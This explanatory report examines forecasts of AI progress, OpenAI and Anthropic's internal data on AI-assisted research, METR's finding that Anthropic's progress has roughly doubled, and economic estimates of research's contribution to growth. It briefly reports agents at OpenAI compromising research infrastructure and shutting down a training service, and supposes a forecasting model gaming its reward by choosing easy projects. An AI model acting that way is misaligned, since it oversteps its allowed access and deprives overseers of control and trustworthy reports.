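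| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if it keeps doubling at the same rate, it will soon go from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two-point gain will predict far too little progress.

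Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme when it came out, was also fairly accurate, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

But these forecasts were not independent, because when AI improved faster than people expected, the forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so a forecaster who raised every estimate would have got those questions wrong.

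Forecasters haven't always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. But in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, five years earlier than they expected.

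Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show that even scoring a forecast can be hard. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the time, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by December. Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who published both forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the first one much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

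METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below the second, but nobody can say which forecast was better because METR's tasks changed during the year. METR measured the November figure on newer and harder tasks. Cotra's revised forecast was about tasks like the old ones, and Cotra warned that METR might not be able to write enough of them. The models might well have exceeded 100 hours on the old kind of task.

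### The difficulties of forecasting one's own progress

A model in charge of AI research would have to forecast progress in a field that it was changing. Human forecasters face some of the same difficulties, but a few are specific to AI.

Forecasters have few past cases to learn from. They improve by making predictions and checking them, but as *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out, a prediction about an event many years away can't be checked until then. Practising on short-term questions may teach the wrong habits, such as expecting little to change.

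AI forecasters have an advantage over human ones because they can practise on past events. Developers give a model only the information available at an earlier date, ask it to predict what came next, and repeat this with different instructions. The Hindustan Times article notes that human forecasters cannot wipe their memories to practise this way.

The method works only if the answers don't leak. The events must not appear in the model's training data, so a recent model can practise on only a few months of AI progress. Web searches can also turn up later articles that reveal the answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, leaks appeared in 1.65% of the search results in one test on past questions, and leaks or chance could still explain the results behind claims that AI matches superforecasters.

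Models can get far more practice at predicting individual experiments than at forecasting progress, because a laboratory can produce thousands of results a year. Both the 6,000 training pairs and Wang and colleagues' records greatly improved predictions. But these records leave out budgets, chips and rival companies, so a model that learned from them might still forecast a year of progress badly.

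Much of the most useful information is unpublished. An outside forecaster doesn't know how well an unreleased model performs, which training runs failed, or how many chips a laboratory will have next spring. A model working inside the laboratory could have all of this, and the improvement from past results suggests that it would benefit. The company leaders' good record also suggests that inside information helps, since they see unreleased models months before anyone else. But they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and optimists did well in these 18 months regardless of what they knew. Even a model inside one laboratory would have to guess what the others are doing.

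A model's training data also ends months before anyone uses the model, so the data may contain nothing about the latest models, including the one being used. Searching the web largely solves this, and the best forecasting systems all do it. Old training data doesn't seem to be the main problem. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on yes-or-no questions was only about one percentage point lower for results that appeared after its training data ended than for earlier ones. More background information improved models' forecasts but left large errors.

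Telling a model that progress is fast doesn't help much either. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a model is instructed to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, it just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what those views imply.

The last difficulty is that a forecaster who runs the research changes the result. If the model forecasts slow progress, the company may buy fewer chips, which will make progress slow. A model rewarded for accurate forecasts could also choose easy projects whose results it can predict. Favouritism towards its own ideas seems to be less of a problem. Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models'.

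Human managers face the same difficulty and deal with it by making a separate forecast for each plan. A model could do the same, forecasting progress with the current number of chips and with twice as many. The company would choose a plan and later check the forecast for that plan. This is called conditional forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought that AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than the best people.

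Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a manager. A laboratory might buy more chips because its research is already going well, so progress would be faster when it bought them even if the extra chips made little difference. To measure the chips' effect, someone has to change the number of chips and keep everything else the same.

The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the game turns out. A laboratory could do something similar on a small scale by starting the same team of agents from the same code several times with different budgets, then comparing the results with the forecaster's prediction for each budget.

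## Records from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders can test a company's models, but only the company has the records that show whether its research is going faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both published some of these records in 2026. Most of the figures count activity, such as hours of agent use or lines of code, which can rise a great deal while research speeds up only a little. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR also estimated how fast the company's models are improving.

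### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

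Running time is a poor measure of work. An agent can finish in minutes what takes a person hours, and the eight hours an agent spent waiting for a crashed training run would count as a full agent-workday. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D. Output grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities. However, measuring by share of output understates planning, because deciding which experiment to run takes a sentence, while the code for it may take hundreds of lines.

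Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rate for long tasks therefore partly measures how well people and agents work together.

Researchers who run experiments now each run more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that time, so the rise could have happened without agents. Agents do seem to have taken over some troubleshooting, which may be better evidence of their effect. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. One team has stopped holding its help sessions.

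OpenAI published these figures when it announced its "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out clearly specified tasks under human direction. OpenAI also took the measurements and decided that it had met the goal. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Given how often people intervened in tasks of four to eight hours, the claim relies heavily on the definition allowing human direction.

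### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all agreed.

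Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers can't interpret the answer without knowing what the question was or how long people spent answering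 it.

On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions. The figure is not comparable to the 35% to 46% that OpenAI reported in October for tasks of two to eight hours, because Anthropic sorts its tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by length. Naam mostly leaves Anthropic's data out of his critique because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

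### From code to research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research the extra code leads to (Kwa, 2026). The analysis is Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with it.

The simplest version uses a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

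Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, about the median of the answers people gave. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The true elasticity might be lower, because more code is of little use without more ideas to test. It might also be higher. Kwa found that the answer barely changes either way:

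| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The amount of code engineers produce equals their coding speed multiplied by the time they spend coding. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, engineers who code faster shift time to the rest of their job, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made them enormously faster at coding. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out.

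The eightfold increase may overstate the gain because a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves about 4.4, and in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, research output rises only 1.84 to 2.08 times. People also use agents to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program Kwa mentions at METR that charts how a project's tasks depend on each other.

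Kwa settles on about 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. That is the gain per researcher from coding agents alone. AI R&D also needs computing power, and Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how AI affects AI research, to account for it:

R&D speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, 2.83 times the labour gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times the R&D. In April, Anthropic put its own speedup "well short of" a sustained doubling. The two estimates are compatible, because a company can more than double what each researcher produces without doubling its rate of progress.

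### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff numbers, code counts and surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

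Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. They had thought a large acceleration was unlikely because improvements tend to get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power.

The conclusion rests partly on METR's comparison of how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period. At the earlier rate, the past year's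 gain would have taken almost two years.

The result of comparing two slopes this way depends on where the break falls. When Anthropic fitted its own trend in April, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a speedup of 1.86, while a break at Opus 4.6, released a few months later, gave 4.28. So little data followed the later break that one very good model, Mythos Preview, could change the slope of the whole line. By October METR had data on more models, and its central figure is close to the lower of Anthropic's two.

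Anthropic also had unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's own tests suggest that Model 2 is unusually useful for research. It scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

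A steady doubling fits the scores, but so does the pattern dprkay suspects: a single jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by a substantial acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier rate of growth. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump of that kind would not repeat every year.

### Why METR credits AI

Anthropic used more computing power to train its models over time, which is the obvious alternative explanation for faster progress. But it explains faster progress only if the growth in computing power itself sped up. If a company triples its training compute every year and this adds seven points a year to its index, continuing to triple it keeps the trend line straight. For compute to bend the line upward, the company would have to more than triple it each year.

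METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas and is confident that faster growth in that compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could instead have hired better researchers, given them more computing power for experiments or found a few unusually good ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

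Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. Fully autonomous work contributed less, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more.

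METR also lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, on which models may be improving faster than on the rest of research. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

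METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further gains over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's ratings of its own automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Those ratings covered only six months, which is too short a period for a reliable projection.

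### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions relied on the redacted material.

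Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

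The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR says that people have to rely on it more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how the hidden evidence fits together. The timing is another reason for caution, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors might well like a company whose progress has doubled.

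There is some reason to trust METR. It takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also criticised Anthropic before, finding in May that the company had not adequately supported its argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low (METR, 2026).

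### Twelve times the output at twice the pace

METR also looked at informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. In October, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

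Part of the explanation is that AI speeds up only some of the work in a project. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 80 of them writing code and analysing results, and the other 20 waiting for training runs, meeting and getting approval. If AI makes the 80 days of work 12 times as fast, that part takes 6.7 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the whole project takes 26.7 days, which is 3.75 times as fast as before.

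Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, and first used it to work out how much a computer gains from extra processors. Let p be the share of the original time that AI affects and s the speedup on that share. If the whole job took one unit of time before, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the rest takes p/s. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

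For p = 0.8 and s = 12, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.067, and the speedup is 3.75. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 5, because the 20 unaffected days would remain.

| Share of the work that AI makes 12 times as fast | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.75 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times |
| 100% | 12 times |

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of zero in the general version of Kwa's model. In practice researchers do more of whatever has become faster, and the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code suggests that they have. Amdahl's law therefore gives a cautious estimate. With an elasticity of 1, a 12-fold speedup on 80% of the work would give 12^0.8, or 7.3, times the output.

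The figure is lower still if computing power doesn't grow along with labour. By Greenblatt's formula, 3.75 times the labour with no extra computing power gives 3.75^0.55, or about 2.1 times the R&D. The less cautious estimate of 7.3 times the labour gives about 3 times the R&D, which is the top of METR's range.

OpenAI's records suggest that computing power is scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the next week the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly put about 85% of the freed chips to other uses, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

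Better research is also only one source of better models. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that improved algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and that the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. If algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast and the rest continues at the same pace, overall progress is 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. The same analysis had earlier estimated that engineering was 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

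That lands close to METR's figure, but I chose the 80 days for the example, and a different split would give a different answer.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure. The calculation shows only that a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true.

### Errors in judging one's own speed

The 12-fold figure may also be wrong. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort. Staff were also comparing the present with a world without AI, whereas METR compared it with Anthropic's recent past, when researchers already had some help from AI.

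People can also overstate gains by counting time saved on work they would not otherwise have done. Someone who has an agent build a tool in an hour that would have taken three days by hand may report a 24-fold gain. But if the tool was barely worth an hour's work, the company has gained very little.

METR showed in 2025 that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In its trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's abstract.

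Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, since the models were far weaker and the developers knew their projects unusually well. It is better evidence of how accurately people judge their own speed. The developers overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their true gain would be about 8 times instead of 12, and the 100-day project would still go 3.3 times as fast. That error is too small to explain the gap between 12 and 2, so the unaffected work and the limits on computing power probably matter more.

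METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on how AI speeds up developers. Kwa explains that METR could not repeat its earlier trial, which required developers to do some of their work without AI, because developers now so strongly prefer to use it. If the people whom AI helps most refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks on which it helps most, a trial will underestimate the gain. METR instead used a survey, in which engineers and researchers reported working about twice as fast, although its earlier trial had cast doubt on such self-reports.

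### More direct measures

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track measures that don't depend on how productive people feel, such as how researchers spend their time. Tracking time would settle much of the uncertainty in Kwa's model, where the same eightfold rise in code could mean that engineers now spend either 17% or 83% of their time coding. It would also show what slows research. For example, if researchers spent most of the week reviewing agents' work, faster coding would add little.

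Another measure is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of labour. If agents replace researchers, a company should spend more on running models for each dollar of salary. OpenAI's median researcher already uses $600 a day of model time, nearly two-thirds of the roughly $950 an expert would earn in a day at the $119 an hour Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. But the capital share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company ran larger experiments, so interpreting it requires data on staff numbers and how much computing power goes to each use.

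Chan and colleagues also want companies to record incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, because a company might automate its research faster than it learns to oversee it. OpenAI had such an incident in July, when it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. The number of recorded incidents could rise because agents were behaving worse, because there were more of them, or because monitors were catching more, so a company would also have to report how many agents it had and how closely it watched them.

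## What past growth says about the value of research and of labour

If AI has helped Anthropic improve its models twice as fast, the value of that speedup to the wider economy depends on how much research contributes to growth. Erdil and Barnett estimated this contribution from US data for 1988 to 2022 and found that it was small. Their data cover R&D in every field, and AI R&D is a small part of that total.

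### Where the fifth comes from

The estimate takes five steps:

1. American labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year.
2. TFP supplied about 0.8 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from capital deepening.
3. R&D financed by private firms supplied about 0.2 points of the growth in TFP, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the American government's statistical agency for employment and prices.
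4. Government-funded R&D supplied about a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2 points.
5. Together that makes 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and 21% of the growth in labour productivity.

The quarter in step 4 comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), *The Returns to Government R&D*. They identified changes in research funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War that were not a response to the state of the economy, and followed productivity for 15 years after each change. When non-defence funding raised the government's stock of R&D by 1%, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. State and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems during that time, and without the effect of those, the gain was about 0.12%. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not measure the effect of defence research with any precision,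 so they counted it as zero.

A later version of the study, from December 2025, lowers the government's share from a quarter to a fifth. That hardly affects the sum, because Fieldhouse and Mertens put the contribution of government R&D at 0.19 points a year in both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for private R&D, 0.2 points, is a bigger problem because it covers only spillovers. Suppose a drug company develops a new treatment, and a competitor studies it and develops a better one. The first company's profit is a direct return on its research, and the help it gave its competitor is a spillover. The Bureau's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* says that measuring the total effect requires adding the direct returns.

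Those appear under capital in the accounts, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a firm's R&D as an asset, like a machine. In the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), R&D contributes 0.1 points as capital, out of labour productivity growth of 2.0% for 1987 to 2024. The Bureau gives the same 0.1 for 1987 to 2022. Adding this brings the total for R&D to 0.5 points, or a quarter of growth. Since the Bureau rounds to the nearest tenth, the true share could be from about 20% to 30%.

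The Bureau also doesn't observe the spillovers directly. It calculates them from this formula:

contribution to growth = rate of return × increase in the stock of R&D / last year's output

If the stock grows by $67 for every $10,000 of output, and each dollar of it yields 30 cents a year in spillovers, output rises by $20, or 0.2%. At 60 cents, it would rise by 0.4%. The result depends directly on the 30% return, which comes from many studies of firms, industries and single projects.

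The evidence for public R&D is much thinner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) assumes a return of 10%, while Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140 to 210% for non-defence research. The Bureau's figure includes defence research, which probably lowers it, but that can't explain most of the gap.

Erdil and Barnett check their result against what firms spend, but the match they find looks like a coincidence. Capital deepening supplied about 50% of productivity growth and private R&D about 10%, so they reason that firms should invest around five times as much in capital as in R&D. Firms do invest in that ratio, about $5 trillion a year against $1 trillion. However, the 10% consists of spillovers, which by definition benefit others, and a firm's spending should be guided by its own direct returns. On the Bureau's figures, R&D contributed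 0.1 points through direct returns and all other capital contributed 0.8, a ratio of eight to one.

### Who gets the credit for new machines

When a baker buys a second oven, growth accounting attributes the extra bread to capital. If the baker bought the oven because somebody had invented a much better one, some of the extra bread should be attributed to research. The Bureau acknowledges in its 2012 note that growth accounting records only the immediate cause, so when new technology makes better equipment possible, all of the resulting growth is attributed to the equipment.

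Suppose research makes every worker and machine 1% more productive. Output rises by 1%, and if firms keep investing the same share of it, the stock of capital eventually grows too, which raises output again. If the elasticity of output is 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, the total rise in output is 1%/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%. This rough correction raises R&D's contribution from 0.5 points to about 0.8, or two-fifths of growth.

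Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds a higher share still. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) breaks down the 2% annual growth in American GDP per person since the 1950s. A rising share of effort going into research contributed 0.7 percentage points, and population growth, which increases the number of people looking for ideas, contributed 0.3. Education contributed 0.5, better use of people's talents 0.3, and a rise in the share of people with jobs 0.2. Capital contributes nothing in this breakdown because Jones counts it only when it grows faster than output, and over this period it didn't.

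| Method | R&D's contribution (points a year) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | 0.4 of 1.9 | 21% |
| The same, plus firms' direct returns | 0.5 of 2.0 | 25% |
| The same, plus the capital that follows from research | about 0.8 of 2.0 | about 40% |
| Jones | 1.0 of 2.0 | 50% |

Jones's figure of one half for research is partly built into the model, which assumes that all TFP growth comes from people searching for ideas, apart from growth due to the better use of talent. Those people include entrepreneurs, most of whose work nobody would record as R&D. Erdil and Barnett call this kind of assumption unsupported, and they have a point, since TFP also rises when firms copy good methods or improve their management. Jones says the figure is less certain than it looks.

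A fifth is near the bottom of the plausible range, and a half is near the top for research in the ordinary sense. But the correction for capital is no reason to favour research over automation in future, because if AI makes ordinary work cheaper, firms will invest part of that gain in new equipment too.

### One per cent more labour, one per cent more research

Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities. They put that of R&D at roughly a fifth of labour's 0.6, or 0.12.

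They concede that the figure for R&D could be higher. A well-known study from 2020 by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues implies about 0.3 if R&D drives all TFP growth, which would put R&D level with capital and at half of labour. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the formula behind such estimates:

growth rate of ideas = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. In the long run, the stock of ideas is proportional to R^(λ/β). For the whole American economy, β is about 3 if λ is 1, so 1% more researchers eventually raises productivity by about a third of a per cent. *The Future of U.S.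 Economic Growth* (2014) gets 0.38 per cent by a similar method.

Even at 0.38, labour has the larger elasticity. But elasticities compare equal percentages, and 1% of all labour is a vastly bigger workforce than 1% of all researchers. Erdil and Barnett themselves say that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. An AI workforce equal to 1% of human labour would therefore raise the number of researchers by about 20% if all of it went into research. The table shows how much output would eventually rise if each elasticity stayed constant:

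| Size of the AI workforce, relative to human labour | All in ordinary work | All in research (elasticity 0.12) | All in research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 14% | 39% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% | 149% |

On Erdil and Barnett's own figures, a small AI workforce would do more good in research than in ordinary work, and ordinary work is worth more only once AI can do nearly as much as everyone now employed. With an elasticity of 0.3, research is worth more in every row. These figures overstate the value of research, because they assume that laboratories, equipment and experiments grow along with the researchers, and because the gains would take many years to arrive. If research's elasticity is halved to allow for the equipment, research is still worth more in the first row. The last row applies the formula far beyond anything in the historical record.

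The rule that it is most valuable to automate the economy's largest expense holds when AI is cheap enough to do everything, but not when there is too little computing power for every task.

### A gain that comes once and a gain that comes every year

Automating ordinary work raises the level of output, while faster research raises its growth rate. Adding these effects, or comparing them without naming a date, leads to confusion.

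Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which labour earns $60. AI takes over a tenth of the work, which used to cost $6, and does it for $3. The economy can use the $3 it saves to produce something else, so output rises by about 3%. It stays 3% higher but doesn't rise by another 3% the following year.

Suppose instead that AI doubles research's contribution to growth, from 0.4 percentage points a year to 0.8. After one year, output is 0.4% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after five years it is 2% higher. After seven and a half years, the gain reaches 3% and overtakes the gain from automation. The cumulative gain from automation is still larger at that point, because automation raised output from the start. The cumulative gain from research catches up after about 15 years.

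Among other things, the example leaves out that automation could continue past a tenth of the work. Each further 1% of labour that AI takes over on the same terms adds 0.3% to output, so AI would have to take over only another 1.3% a year to match the gain from research. With nine-tenths of the work left, it could continue at that rate for almost 70 years. Erdil and Barnett expect automation to spread in this way, a few more tasks at a time.

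The boost to growth from more research, however, fades. In Jones's formula, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth of ideas at first, but the easier ideas then run out sooner and growth drifts back to its old rate. Output stays at a higher level, so a single increase in research also gives a one-off gain, but it arrives slowly. With this slowdown, research would overtake automation after about eight years with an elasticity of 0.3, or ten with 0.12. To keep growth permanently higher, research effort would have to grow faster every year than it did before. AI might make that possible if it also improved itself, which is the argument for the software feedback loop.

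The example also assumes that people who lose work to AI soon find other work that is just as productive, and that discoveries bring benefits immediately. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate of 8 to 15 years suggests that the benefits take much longer to arrive, at least for government-funded research. And the same model can do both research and other work, so nobody has to choose between the two uses.

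### Objections to the accounting

Research labour was scarce throughout the period the American record covers, because scientists take decades to train, each can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and few people are suited to the work. Past shares might therefore be a poor guide to a world with millions of AI researchers. Ideas also differ from labour such as bookkeeping, where an agent does the work of one bookkeeper. Everyone can use an idea at once, so an agent that invents a better battery improves every battery made afterwards.

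Erdil and Barnett would answer that an AI that ends the shortage of researchers also ends the shortage of every other kind of worker. They add that software had already automated large parts of research, including much of the programming, without any dramatic acceleration. That argument was reasonable in March 2025, when coding agents were new and most organisations hadn't learned to use them. It is now less convincing for AI R&D, because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast. It may still be right for science in general. Jones points out that steam engines, electricity and computers all automated a lot of work, yet American growth stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years.

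Other critics think that the accounts miss most of research's spillovers. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing them one by one. (This is Benjamin Jones, a different economist, writing with the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers.) They imagine the country stopping all its research for a year and then carrying on where it left off. It would save one year's spending on R&D and be one year's growth poorer ever after. The benefit of each dollar is then

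(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth that research causes, r is the discount rate, which makes future gains count for less, and x/y is R&D's share of output. With g at 1.8%, x/y at 2.7% and r at 5%, each dollar yields about $13.

That baseline credits research with all growth, which is certainly too much. Jones and Summers lower the estimate to account for delays, the cost of new equipment and progress that needs no formal R&D. They raise it to account for better health, benefits to other countries and product improvements that price statistics miss. ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, summarises their range as $4 to $20 in benefits for each dollar spent.

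With Erdil and Barnett's 0.4%, the same formula still gives about $3. Research can therefore be an excellent investment even if it supplies only a small part of growth, because the country spends so little on it. This supports the first row of the workforce table, where the next unit of effort may do more good in research even if ordinary work contributes more in total.

Erdil and Barnett accept that spillovers could be larger than the data show, but they doubt that R&D could explain most TFP growth, because productivity differs between countries and periods for so many other reasons. They also argue that a company will tend to put its AI where customers pay, because it can't charge for benefits that go to others. This is a good argument about revenue, but it doesn't make the research less valuable to everyone else.

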